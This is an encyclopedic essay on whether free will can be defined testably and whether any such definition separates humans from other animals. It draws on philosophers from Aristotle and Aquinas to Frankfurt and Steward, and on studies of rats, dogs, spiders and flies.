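# Testable definitions of free will, and whether any of them separates humans from other animals

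## What free will is, and what a testable definition would have to do

Free will is the control over their choices and actions that people need to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, mostly over whether anyone could have such control if every event has earlier causes. Biologists, psychologists and physicists have since joined the debate, and some of them have tried to define free will so that an observer could test whether a given creature has it. Their attempts bear on the old question of where humans stand among the animals, because there might be a test for free will that people pass and other animals fail.

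Most people would expect free will to separate humans from other animals. Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, begins *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, by conceding that the obvious answer is "no". The Polish philosopher Józef Bremer wrote in the introduction to a 2013 survey of the debate that free decisions distinguish us from animals, which are governed by instincts and reflexes. Słuszkiewicz (2024) quotes that passage in *Of Rats and Men I* as the mainstream view, but thinks it is badly wrong about both animals and how people decide. The disagreement is hard to settle without first deciding what to look for, and philosophers have no agreed definition of free will, as Hejlesen (2024) points out in *Dynamics of Freedom*.

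### What philosophers mean by the term

They do mostly agree on the role free will plays. Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, describes it as the kind and degree of control that agents need to deserve blame or praise for what they do. To deserve blame in the philosophers' sense is to merit it just for having done the thing, whatever good or harm the blaming does. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls this "basic desert". A parent may scold a two-year-old, or a trainer a puppy, simply because scolding works, and that doesn't require the child or the puppy to deserve blame in this sense.

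According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), some philosophers define free will as the strongest control condition necessary for moral responsibility, "whatever that turns out to be". An experimenter can't test for free will under this definition without first specifying what that condition is.

Philosophers have two main candidates for what free will is. One is the ability to do otherwise, which means having the power to act differently at the time. The other is sourcehood, which means being the true origin of one's action, whether or not one had alternatives. A woman who signs a contract in the ordinary way meets both conditions, because she could have put the pen down and the signing came from her. If somebody grips her hand and drags it across the paper, she meets neither. Many philosophers require both conditions, some require only one, and they dispute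 whether responsibility requires alternatives at all.

The best-known threat to either is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. The ancient Stoics thought this was true of everything, including human choices. If they were right, causes already at work before the woman was born led step by step to her signing the contract this morning.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Chrysippus, a Stoic, argued that an action is up to you when it results from your own choice among the options as you see them, not from external compulsion. Later compatibilists similarly argue that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take freedom away, but that causation alone does not.

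Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen gave the argument its standard modern form: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts aren't either. The argument leaves open whether determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree about whether free will exists. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) think some creatures have it. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and libertarian, thought that a man acts freely when he himself, and no other being, causes the decision of his will.

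Free will sceptics believe that nobody has the kind of free will that moral responsibility would require. Spinoza held this view in the seventeenth century, and Pereboom defends it today.

None of these positions alone draws a line between species. Determinism is a thesis about the whole of nature, so if it rules out free will in chimpanzees, it also rules it out in humans. If the sceptics are right, neither has free will. Libertarians have mostly reserved free will for humans, but Steward, who thinks many animals have the power to act or refrain, regards that as special pleading. Any line has to be based on a particular capacity that humans have and other animals lack.

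The search for such a capacity should interest incompatibilists as well as compatibilists, who explain free will in terms of ordinary psychological abilities. Levy notes that incompatibilists typically accept responsiveness to reasons, one of the compatibilists' favourite capacities, as necessary for free action, and deny only that it is sufficient. A creature that failed a good test of it would then lack free will on either view. If it passed, some compatibilists would say it had free will, and everyone else would say it had met one of the conditions.

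### Operational definitions

An operational definition states what observation or measurement would show that something has a property. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927. He argued that the meaning of length, for example, is the set of operations used to measure it. Psychologists took up the idea because many of their terms, such as hunger, fear and intelligence, refer to things nobody can see directly.

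Hunger shows why such definitions are useful and what can go wrong with them. An experimenter can define a rat's hunger as the amount it eats or as the effort it will make to get food, and the two measures usually agree. But in 1950 Neal Miller and colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was freely available and worked less hard for it when it was not. Each definition gives a clear answer about whether those rats were hungrier than normal, but the answers conflict. To choose between the definitions, we have to go back to what we wanted the word "hunger" for.

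Free will presents the same problem, but worse, because people use the term for more than one purpose. Racine (2017), in *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, uses it for a basic ability to envision options and choose between them, and keeps "freedom" for the further ability to carry out the choice. In this usage, a prisoner who decides to leave a locked cell has free will but not the freedom to leave. Racine also quotes a group of neuroscientists who think it useful to study willed behaviour without trying to determine whether free will exists. That is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but the resulting measurements are evidence about free will only if someone can explain how they relate to it.

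Some researchers have operationalised free will by asking people about it. In experiments by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues that Levy describes, participants imagined a future supercomputer that predicts every human action without error, which served as a proxy for determinism. They then judged whether a bank robber in that world acted of his own free will, the study's measure of free will, and whether he deserved blame. A strong majority answered yes to both questions. Later work cast doubt on whether participants in such studies grasp the determinism. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that only 47 per cent of their participants judged that a person in a concrete deterministic case could not have acted otherwise, and only 32 per cent did so when the case was abstract. Such surveys measure how people apply the concept of free will. Other animals cannot answer them, and people's answers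 would not determine whether those animals have free will.

### The four requirements

To answer the question about people and animals, a definition of free will has to meet four requirements.

1. It is testable.
2. Ordinary humans pass.
3. Other animals fail.
4. What it measures bears on freedom.

A definition can easily meet three of them. For example, a laboratory can test the definition "has a human genome" with a cheek swab, and every human passes while every other animal fails. But a man has the same genome when he is sleepwalking, in a coma or choosing a career, even though his control over his actions differs enormously between those conditions. This is good evidence that the genome is the wrong thing to measure.

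The definition "moves by itself" meets that requirement better. The sleeper and the chooser differ in how they move, and a man carried off by the wind has lost control of where he goes. An observer can test the definition with a camera, and both ordinary people and worms pass.

Another possible definition is that a creature has free will if it has an immaterial soul that starts its actions. If humans had such souls and animals did not, and the souls did what their defenders believe, that would bear directly on freedom. But a movement started by a soul might look exactly like one caused by nerves alone, so the definition can't be tested unless it specifies some observable difference.

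A definition can also exclude too many people. "Can write out the reasons for and against an act before doing it" is testable, is related to freedom, and excludes every other animal. But it also excludes adults who cannot write, including everyone who lived before writing was invented.

In the requirement that ordinary humans pass, "ordinary" means typical adults. A test isn't bad just because newborn babies fail it, since, as Hejlesen observes, the law already gives limited responsibility to young children and to people with severe intellectual disabilities. The requirement that other animals fail is much harder to meet. It covers well over a million known species, of which psychologists have studied very few, and a single crow or octopus that passes violates it. An animal's failure is also weaker evidence than a pass, because the animal may fail through boredom, fear or poor eyesight, or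 because the experimenter gave people an easier version of the task.

### An old difficulty

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, and neither does someone who gives a friend poison believing it is medicine. Aristotle thought it absurd to deny that acts from anger and appetite are voluntary, partly because it would then follow that no animal or child ever acts voluntarily.

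Aristotle held that children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. He defined choice as deliberate desire for things in our own power, and described deliberation as working backwards from a goal. A doctor takes it for granted that he is to heal, asks what would bring that about, then what would bring about that step, and so on until he reaches something he can do now. If he meets an impossibility on the way, he gives up. Aristotle gives no observations of animals to support his claim, but his account of deliberation is detailed enough that one could look for it in them.

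His line fits poorly with the definition of free will as the control that praise and blame require, because he ties praise and blame to voluntary action, which animals are capable of. The philosopher Paul Carron reads him as accepting that we may aptly praise and blame children and animals for what they cause through their own conscious activity, even though they are not responsible over time.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, took over Aristotle's distinction and tried to explain it. In *Of Free-will*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers a sheep that sees a wolf. Unlike a stone, which falls without judging anything, the sheep judges that it should flee, but it does so by natural instinct. A man judges by using his reason to compare things, and since reason can reach opposite conclusions in practical matters, his judgement could go either way.

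*Question Twenty-Four*, from Aquinas's disputed questions on truth, includes an article on whether animals have free choice. Aquinas grants them "a sort of conditional freedom", meaning that they act if they judge that they should and refrain if they do not. But they cannot judge their own judgement. A man can ask whether his fear of a wolf is a good guide to what he should do, and Aquinas located "the whole root of freedom" in that ability. It comes close to what psychologists now study as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states.

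Aquinas also named signs that an observer could check. He wrote that all swallows build their nests alike and that bees are skilled at making honeycombs and nothing else. If animals reasoned about what to do, one would expect individuals to differ more and each to have a wider range of skills. These observations support his claim and make it testable in a way that Aristotle's was not, because an observer could find animals of one species solving a problem in different ways, which Aquinas thought did not happen.

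Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, accepted that other animals have will, a result the others had tried to avoid. In *Leviathan*, he described deliberation as an alternating succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about an action, which ends when the creature either acts or gives the action up as impossible. He defined the will as the last appetite or aversion before the act. Other animals go through the same succession, so on this account they deliberate and must also have will. He rejected the older definition of will as rational appetite because it would make voluntary action against reason impossible, and people act voluntarily against reason all the time.

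Thomas Hobbes disputed liberty and necessity with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, in the 1640s. Bramhall held that children, fools, madmen and beasts act spontaneously but not freely, because free action requires the power to choose by reason. Hobbes replied that a horse deliberates as a man does. It backs away from a strange figure in the road, then comes forward again to avoid the spur, just as a man moves towards an action and draws back from it as hope and fear pull on him. Hobbes thought a creature has liberty if it can do a thing when it has the will to do it, and refrain from it when it has the will to refrain. He called it absurd to require that the creature also be able to will what to will.

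Hobbes's definition is close to testable, because an observer can see both hesitation and its end. Ordinary people meet the definition, and so do horses. Bramhall could fairly reply that Hobbes had made it too easy to meet, but he would then need to explain how an observer could recognize rational election.

Descartes offered something of that kind in 1637. He thought that animals were natural automata, without souls or thought. *The use of scripture in the beast machine controversy* recounts that he denied them souls because he could explain their actions adequately without doing so. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* opens with the passage in which he gives two ways to tell a machine in human shape from a human being. The first is language. One might build a machine that utters words when somebody touches it in a certain place, but it could never put words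 or other signs together as we do to declare our thoughts. The second is action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others because it would not act from knowledge. Descartes applied both tests to animals. They test for thought, and he would have needed a further argument to get from thought to freedom, but they have the form that a testable definition needs because they specify a performance that people manage and other animals supposedly do not.

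### Association and Morgan's canon

All these disputes depend on how much thinking an observer should attribute to an animal when it does something a person would do by thinking. In *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas considers a hard case, in which a hound follows a stag to a crossroads. The hound sniffs at two roads, finds no scent on either, and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas denied that the hound reasons. He argued that clocks also move in an orderly way, but the reason behind their order belongs to the clockmaker. Similarly, he held that the order in the hound's behavior comes from God, who gave it its natural inclinations.

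Few scientists would now give that explanation, but another of Aquinas's has lasted better. He argued that people's ability to train animals with favours and beatings does not show that animals choose. In his account, an animal remembers past treatment and so comes to see one thing as friendly and another as hostile, and after a beating, fear is enough to make it obey.

Psychologists now call this associative learning, which means learning to link events or actions to outcomes without insight into why they are linked. It has two main forms. In one, an animal links an event to an outcome, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a sound shortly before food arrived and, after enough repetitions, salivated at the sound. In the other, an animal links its own action to an outcome. Edward Thorndike studied this in the 1890s by shutting hungry cats in boxes that a loop or a lever would open. A cat scrabbled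 about until it happened to hit the lever, and over repeated trials it escaped faster. Its escape times mostly fell gradually, without the sudden drop one would expect if it had seen how the latch worked, so Thorndike concluded that success had merely strengthened the successful movement.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the process into an equation in 1972. In a simplified form for a single signal, the change in the strength *V* of an association on each trial is

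Δ*V* = *a*(λ − *V*)

where λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The animal learns in proportion to its surprise. With λ = 1 and *a* = 0.3, the strength goes from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial, to 0.51 on the second and to about 0.66 on the third, and it levels off as the outcome stops being surprising. Nothing in the equation stands for a reason or a plan, or for an alternative that the animal considered and rejected. Yet learning of this kind can produce behaviour that looks clever to anyone who comes in late.

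The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan owned a fox terrier, Tony, that let itself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with its head. Morgan had watched Tony learn to do this. The dog used to push its head between the railings to look at the road, and one day it did so under the latch and the gate swung open. A passer-by who hadn't seen this would have supposed that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan set out what psychologists call Morgan's canon, the rule that an observer should not explain an action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well.

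Morgan's canon is a rule about evidence, and following it does not establish that animals lack higher faculties. Morgan later added that an observer may explain behaviour by a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. It is also not always obvious which explanation is simpler. One general ability to reason may be a simpler explanation than forty separate associations, each with its own history of rewards that nobody witnessed. People learn by association too, so a person's success at the same task may also come from association rather than reasoning.

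Experimenters apply the canon by looking for a situation where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Aquinas's hound might have worked by exclusion, or it might have learned on earlier hunts to run down the next road without sniffing after finding no scent on two others. At a crossroads with three exits, it would behave the same way in either case. If there were a fourth exit and the stag had taken it, a hound that works by exclusion should stop to sniff at the third road, while one following the learned habit should run straight down it.

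## The ability to do otherwise

It is hard to test whether a hound that ran down the third road could have taken the second, partly because "could have" has more than one meaning. Incompatibilists usually mean that the hound might have taken the second road even if everything up to that moment, including the state of its brain, had been exactly the same. Many compatibilists mean that it would have taken the second road if it had wanted to. An experimenter can test the compatibilist version by putting meat on the second road and seeing whether the hound takes it. Nobody knows how to test the incompatibilist version, but there is a serious argument for insisting on it.

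### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's argument that determinism would leave our acts out of our hands has a formal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) lays out in seven steps. Let *H* be a full description of the world at some moment before there were any agents, *L* all the laws of nature, and *P* any truth at all, such as that a woman signed a contract this morning. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then". N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. The argument uses two rules:

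- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Now suppose that determinism is true.

1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*). The past and the laws together entail every other truth, which is what determinism means.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. N*H*. Nobody has any choice about the remote past.
5. N(*L* → *P*), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
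6. N*L*. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
7. N*P*, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta. Nobody, including the woman, had any choice about whether she signed.

The argument relies mostly on Beta, which seems obvious in ordinary cases. For example, nobody had a choice about whether an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, or about whether such a strike would kill most of the dinosaurs, so nobody had a choice about whether most of the dinosaurs died.

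In 1996, however, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose that nobody tossed a coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody had a choice about the fact that it landed neither heads nor tails. But somebody could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and suggested new definitions of N. In one version, roughly, N*p* means that nothing anyone could have done might have made *p* false. A toss might have produced heads, so the coin is no longer a counterexample. Hausmann argues that the repaired argument is valid and that critics should focus on its premises.

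Compatibilists question what those premises imply. They agree that nobody can affect the past, because causes come before their effects. But that doesn't mean we must hold every detail of the past constant when we ask what the woman could have done this morning. Her signing depended on her choice, which depended on her reasons. If she had seen better reasons to refuse, she would have refused, and compatibilists think this is all that "could have" requires.

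Neither side's case distinguishes humans from other animals. *P* can be any truth, including that a dog chased a stick, so if the argument is sound and determinism is true, the dog and the woman are equally powerless. If determinism is false, the argument applies to neither of them.

### Why nobody can replay a choice

The philosopher Mark Balaguer describes the experiment that would test the incompatibilist version in *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*. He imagines a man called Ralph who cannot decide between two options and eventually picks one. God then rolls the universe back to just before the choice and replays it a hundred times. If nothing determines the choice and the options are evenly balanced, Ralph should pick each about fifty times. If determinism is true, he will pick the same one every time.

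An experimenter can only test whether a person could have chosen otherwise by offering the choice again, and by then the person has changed. They remember their first choice and may be bored with it or feel they ought to be consistent. Rats change too, since by the Rescorla-Wagner equation even one rewarded trial strengthens an association. Using a fresh animal each time doesn't help, because even genetically identical animals in closely controlled conditions, including fruit flies, differ in details that nobody can measure. Different choices on two trials may therefore be due to differences between the choosers, and matching choices don't rule out that the choice was open both times.

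In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley, a physicist at the University of Warwick, argues that watching for longer would not help either. He imagines a clockwork figure at a fairground that pours a cup of tea when someone puts in a coin, then either drinks the tea or leaves it on the table. He improves the machine in stages.

At first the figure drinks every time. Then it drinks every other time, so the outcome depends on the position of its cogs as well as the coin. Next, Hadley hides the mechanism in a box with a yes/no lever. One wheel flips the lever at every turn, and another flips it at every seventh. Anyone who knows the design and the current position of the wheels can predict what the figure will do, but a spectator will already find this difficult. With ten cogs that each have ten settings, the box has ten billion internal states. A cog that moves the lever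 once every 999,983 turns would make the figure seem to act on a whim.

These machines are all deterministic. Hadley then adds randomness. He takes a list of random numbers and cuts it into a wheel, leaving a tooth for an odd number and a gap for an even one, much as a musical box stores a tune. The figure's decisions now have the statistics of random numbers, although the maker fixed them all in advance. Alternatively, a fast clock inside the box could set the lever according to whether the coin drops on an odd or an even nanosecond. Finally, the box could measure the spin of a particle, which according to quantum theory gives either result with equal probability.

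From outside the box, these last versions look alike. One could record the results of the quantum device, cut them into a wheel, and build a clockwork figure that makes the same decisions in the same order. Physicists can distinguish quantum randomness from any classical imitation, but they do it by making a great many measurements on pairs of entangled particles kept far apart and isolated from their surroundings. Hadley thinks it inconceivable that such conditions exist in anyone's head. He concludes that no test of an agent's decisions could show that they are undetermined, and he proposes testing instead whether the agent changes its behaviour when somebody challenges it to.

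His argument is convincing as far as behaviour goes. It doesn't rule out opening the box.

### Is indeterminism in the brain an open question?

Balaguer thinks that whether people could have done otherwise depends on what happens inside them when they decide, and that nobody has found the answer yet. He focuses on "torn decisions", in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. People make such decisions about breakfast, and sometimes about whether to take a good job in a bad city when the deadline is tonight. Balaguer argues that if a torn decision is wholly undetermined at the moment of choice, the person has a libertarian kind of free will. "Wholly undetermined" means that, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, the tied options are roughly equally probable, and nothing outside the person's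 conscious reasons and thought influences which one the person chooses.

Critics object that this makes the choice a matter of luck. If Ralph picks each option fifty times in a hundred replays, with nothing in his psychology changing, it is hard to see how he controls the outcome. Balaguer replies that Ralph chooses in every replay, and that his choices should vary because he is torn. If they never varied, something other than his conscious reasons would have to be pushing him. This shows that the choice can be Ralph's own even though it could have gone the other way, but it is less clear that he has more control than he would in a deterministic world. Hadley points out that a Geiger counter also gives undetermined results, and nobody thinks it is free. Balaguer can answer that a Geiger counter has no conscious reasons, but then his account of free will depends largely on conscious reasons,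 not just on indeterminism.

Balaguer doesn't claim to know that any torn decisions are undetermined. Quantum mechanics contains probabilistic laws, but physicists disagree about whether hidden facts fix the outcomes, and he finds no good evidence either way. Neuroscientists treat the release of chemical signals between nerve cells as probabilistic, because a cell sometimes fires without releasing any and sometimes releases some without firing. But they leave open whether the particles involved follow deterministic laws.

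If somebody found indeterminism there, it probably wouldn't be unique to humans. Balaguer's examples of events that may be undetermined include the decisions of chimpanzees and parakeets. In the early 1950s, Bernard Katz and colleagues first described the haphazard release of signalling chemicals in the nerves that drive frogs' muscles.

Torn decisions might be more distinctively human. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, distinguishes them from a shopper's choice of one of ten identical cans of soup, which involves no feeling of conflict. A rat that turns left in a symmetrical maze may be more like the shopper than like Ralph. But Balaguer defines torn decisions by how they feel, and a rat can't say how it feels. Even if only humans felt torn, they would differ from rats in that experience and not in the indeterminism, which both would share.

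### Two-way powers

Steward accepts that animals have alternatives, and she thinks this makes incompatibilism more believable. In her article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she discusses rusting iron. People say that oxygen and water act on the iron, but they could equally say that the iron acts on the oxygen and water. Rusting is inevitable when the three come together. Oxygen has a power to rust iron but no power to refrain from doing so.

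Steward takes the term "one-way power" from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate's power to dissolve in water is one-way, and so is a plant's power to photosynthesise in sunlight. A person's power to raise her arm is two-way, because in exactly the same circumstances she can raise it or leave it where it is.

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) builds on this distinction to develop a view she calls agency incompatibilism. She worries that determinism would leave nobody to blame, whereas incompatibilists have usually worried that it would make blame unfair because people could not have avoided what they did. She thinks that to act is to settle, at the time, what one's body will do. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled every movement, the agent would have nothing left to settle, so there would be no actions. There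 would then be no moral responsibility, since only something that can act can be morally responsible.

Steward argues mainly against the causal theory of action, according to which an action is a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Beliefs and desires could do this in a deterministic world, so if the theory is correct, her argument fails. She objects that nobody has explained what "the right way" is. Donald Davidson, who held the theory, described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and whose horror at the thought makes him loosen his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Steward adds that people often pace about or fiddle with things without any obvious belief or desire causing them to.

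The causal theory also makes it hard to say whether animals act, because it is hard to say what they believe. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, answers with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A spider walks across the ground. Then a child ties strings to its legs and makes them move in exactly the same way. Anyone can see that the spider moved its legs in the first case and the child moved them in the second, without knowing whether spiders have beliefs.

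On Steward's view, something an animal does is an action if there is some description of it under which the animal could have refrained. Instinctive behaviour can meet this test. Steward allows that a bored cat may be unable to refrain from stalking a mouse it has just seen, but the cat still settles which way to go round a tussock, how fast to creep and when to stop and look. The stalking is therefore an action, because the cat could have refrained from stalking the mouse by that route and at that pace.

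More complex animals have more latitude. A dog can decide whether to urinate now or chase a thrown stick. Spiders have less freedom, but Steward is struck by Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson's observation of *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, in the rainforest of north-eastern Australia. After several ways of luring another spider out of the middle of its web had failed, the *Portia* disappeared for about an hour. Then it came out on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread, swung in and ate the other spider. Instinct gave it the goal, but Steward thinks the spider itself settled how to reach it.

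Steward draws the line for agency far below humans. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, changes direction according to a few factors such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If these fix all its movements, it settles nothing and isn't an agent. A cow wandering across a field probably is an agent. Steward still reserves moral responsibility for humans, because other animals lack the necessary understanding and perhaps enough freedom from instinct. She thinks they probably also lack what she calls full-blown free will, which involves choosing one's own values and way of life.

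The two-way power is as hard to test as Ralph's choice. *Portia*'s detour is good evidence that it can adapt its route to its surroundings, but a deterministic creature could do that too. To show that the spider could have stayed where it was in exactly those circumstances, someone would have to replay them. Steward relies instead on the fact that infants already treat animals and objects very differently. She thinks the simplest explanation of why this is useful is that animals really do work differently. That is a reason to take agency seriously, but treating animals as sources of their own movement might be just as useful if their movements were deterministic but too complicated to predict. She accepts that physicists could prove her wrong by showing that determinism is true.

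Some philosophers think only humans have the relevant powers. Tallis (2021), in *Beastly freedom?*, traces human freedom to five features. People have a fully developed awareness of things, which they share with one another. They act on intentions, beliefs and reasons. They consider possibilities explicitly and tell each other about them. They have a developed sense of the future, which draws on an explicit past. They can stand back from the material world and use its laws, as they do in science. Tallis thinks it reasonable to suppose that animals lack the beliefs and thoughts that agency needs, or have them to a far lesser degree, but he admits there is no direct evidence for this.

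Tallis and Steward disagree less than they appear to. Most of the features Tallis describes concern what a creature understands about its options, while Steward's two-way powers require only that it has options. A dog may be able to go either way round a pond without ever thinking of the route it doesn't take as a possibility. If so, Tallis could be right about what is special in humans and Steward could be right that the dog had an alternative, but the ability to do otherwise would not be what makes humans special.

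### Acting differently if one had wanted to

Compatibilist definitions are easier to test, because they don't require holding the past fixed. In the eighteenth century, David Hume defined liberty much as Hobbes had, as the power to act or not act as the will determines. Later philosophers turned this into the conditional analysis, which says that a creature could have done otherwise if it would have done so had it chosen or wanted to. By this test, the woman who signed the contract could have done otherwise, since she would have put the pen down if she had wanted to, but the woman whose hand somebody dragged across the paper could not.

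An experimenter tests this by changing what the creature wants and watching whether its behaviour changes too. A dog that ignores a whistle in the park may come at once when it learns that the whistle means liver. If it goes to the left-hand bowl for sausage, its owner can swap the bowls, or let it eat sausage until it would rather have something else. It would be very surprising if the dog still went left. The conditional analysis requires only that the dog's actions depend on its wants, however it acquired them, so the test works even if the dog has only learned associations.

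Rats can pass or fail this test, depending on how much training they have had. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, taught some of them to associate the pellets with being ill. When these rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. They had never fallen ill after pressing it, so they pressed less because they wanted the pellets less. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the pellets had become unpleasant to them. Their pressing had become a habit and no longer depended on what they wanted. People have such habits too, such as driving to their old house by mistake after they move.

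So the test can distinguish controlled behaviour from habit, in rats and in people. A harder problem is that some unfree people pass it. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined a man who is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he wanted to, so on the conditional analysis he could have taken one. But he couldn't have, because his aversion stops him from wanting one.

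The natural repair is to add that the man with the phobia must also have been able to want a sweet. In *What is Liberty?*, Córdoba, Dupré and colleagues report this demand from critics of compatibilism, who say that free will requires more than free action. But the repair uses the word "able", which the analysis was meant to explain. Saying that he would have wanted a sweet if he had wanted to want one doesn't help, because he may wish to be rid of his phobia and still have it.

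An experimenter can't directly make the man want a red sweet, but can offer him money to eat one. Most people who didn't fancy a sweet would change their minds for a thousand pounds, but a man with a severe phobia might not. This test is stricter than the definition because it checks whether his wants respond to his circumstances, as well as whether his actions follow his wants. An ordinary dog passes it, but a dog so terrified of fireworks that it won't leave its hiding place even for sausage does not. The test detects a real loss of freedom, but both people and dogs can suffer that loss.

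Many compatibilists now also require the ability to examine one's own reasons critically and sometimes change them. They point out that adults can do this, unlike young children and simpler creatures. This ability may well separate humans from dogs, but a dog that lacks it can still do otherwise when it wants to.

### Responsibility without alternatives

All of this assumes that alternatives matter. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that they don't. He rejected what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, the view that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided.

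Frankfurt begins with a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make Jones act, but he acts on his original decision. It seems fair to hold him responsible, although no reasonable person could have refused. Frankfurt anticipated the objection that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the punishment, so he changed the example.

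In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make him decide differently, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. Black can predict the choice because, for example, Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Jones does what Black wants for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black's presence made other actions impossible but played no part in why Jones acted. Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower principle, which excuses a person who acted as he did *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

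One common reply, the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Jones did have a small alternative. In the version given in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. In Steward's version, if Black had taken control of Jones's brain, the result would have been Black's action, so Jones could at least have avoided performing the action himself. John Martin Fischer and Derk Pereboom think that such alternatives are too slight to matter, since an involuntary twitch would not make Jones any less blameworthy. Steward agrees that her alternatives don't make blame fair, but she says they matter because without them there would be no agent at all.

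If Frankfurt is right, checking for alternatives is the wrong way to look for a difference between people and animals. Suppose a dog's owner wants it to get into the car and, in case it hesitates, has a piece of sausage in her pocket that it could never resist. The dog jumps in because it likes going for drives, and the sausage stays in her pocket. Like Jones, the dog could not have done otherwise, but it acted because it wanted to. People who would blame Jones would still not think the dog deserved praise. Their reason for treating the two differently would have to come from how Jones and the dog were moved to act, since neither had more alternatives than the other.

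## Spontaneous and variable behaviour

A dog that jumps into a car is usually responding to something outside itself, such as an open door or its owner's voice. Some biologists look for free will in behaviour that has no external trigger. They study whether an animal can start an action by itself and whether it can vary what it does while its surroundings stay the same, both of which experimenters can measure even in flies.

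### Free will as a biological trait

In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), Brembs, a neurobiologist who works mainly on invertebrates, proposed redefining free will as a brain function that evolved like any other. On his account, an animal has free will to the extent that its brain can start actions without an outside trigger and control how much they vary. Free will is then a matter of degree, so biologists should ask how much of it an animal has.

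Such an ability could evolve because predictable animals are easier to catch. Many fish escape a sudden change of pressure on one side by bending into a C and darting the other way. The tentacled snake exploits this by triggering the reflex with a part of its body further back, so that the fish darts into its mouth. A bird called the painted redstart startles camouflaged flies into jumping, then catches them against the bright sky. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they run from a puff of air at angles that vary too much for a predator to anticipate.

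Too much variation would also be harmful, since an animal that always tried something new would never get good at anything. Brembs therefore expects brains to adjust how much behaviour varies, and there is evidence that they do. A fly held in place normally tries to turn left and right about equally often. If an experimenter heats it with an infrared beam whenever it tries to turn left, it learns to stop.

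Brembs calls a behaviour an action, as opposed to a response, if nobody can find a stimulus for it or if its timing and size vary so widely that "response" is no longer a useful description. In one of his examples, experimenters removed a leech's nervous system from its body and repeatedly stimulated it with the same electrical pulse. Sometimes it produced the pattern of signals for swimming and sometimes the pattern for crawling. The preparation had no sense organs, so sights or smells could not have caused the difference. The experiment is good evidence that variation can come from inside a nervous system, but few people would say that the leech's isolated nervous system had free will.

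### Two-stage models

On most views, the leech preparation has no reason to prefer swimming to crawling. Brembs accounts for such reasons with a two-stage model, an idea that goes back to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In the first stage, the brain generates options, partly by chance. In the second, the creature selects one according to its desires, motives and character. Brembs compares this to evolution, in which mutations arise at random and natural selection keeps the useful ones.

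Suppose a man is deciding where to eat. Three restaurants happen to come to mind, and he chooses the Thai one because he loves noodles. On another evening he might have thought of a different three. His tastes explain his choice, but nobody could have predicted it from his tastes alone.

The model shows how behaviour can be both variable and motivated, but incompatibilists want more than this. Once the three restaurants have come to mind, the man's tastes determine which one he chooses, so he could not then have chosen differently. Balaguer's Ralph needs the choice itself to be open. Compatibilists don't need real chance in the first stage, because any process that supplies a good variety of options would do.

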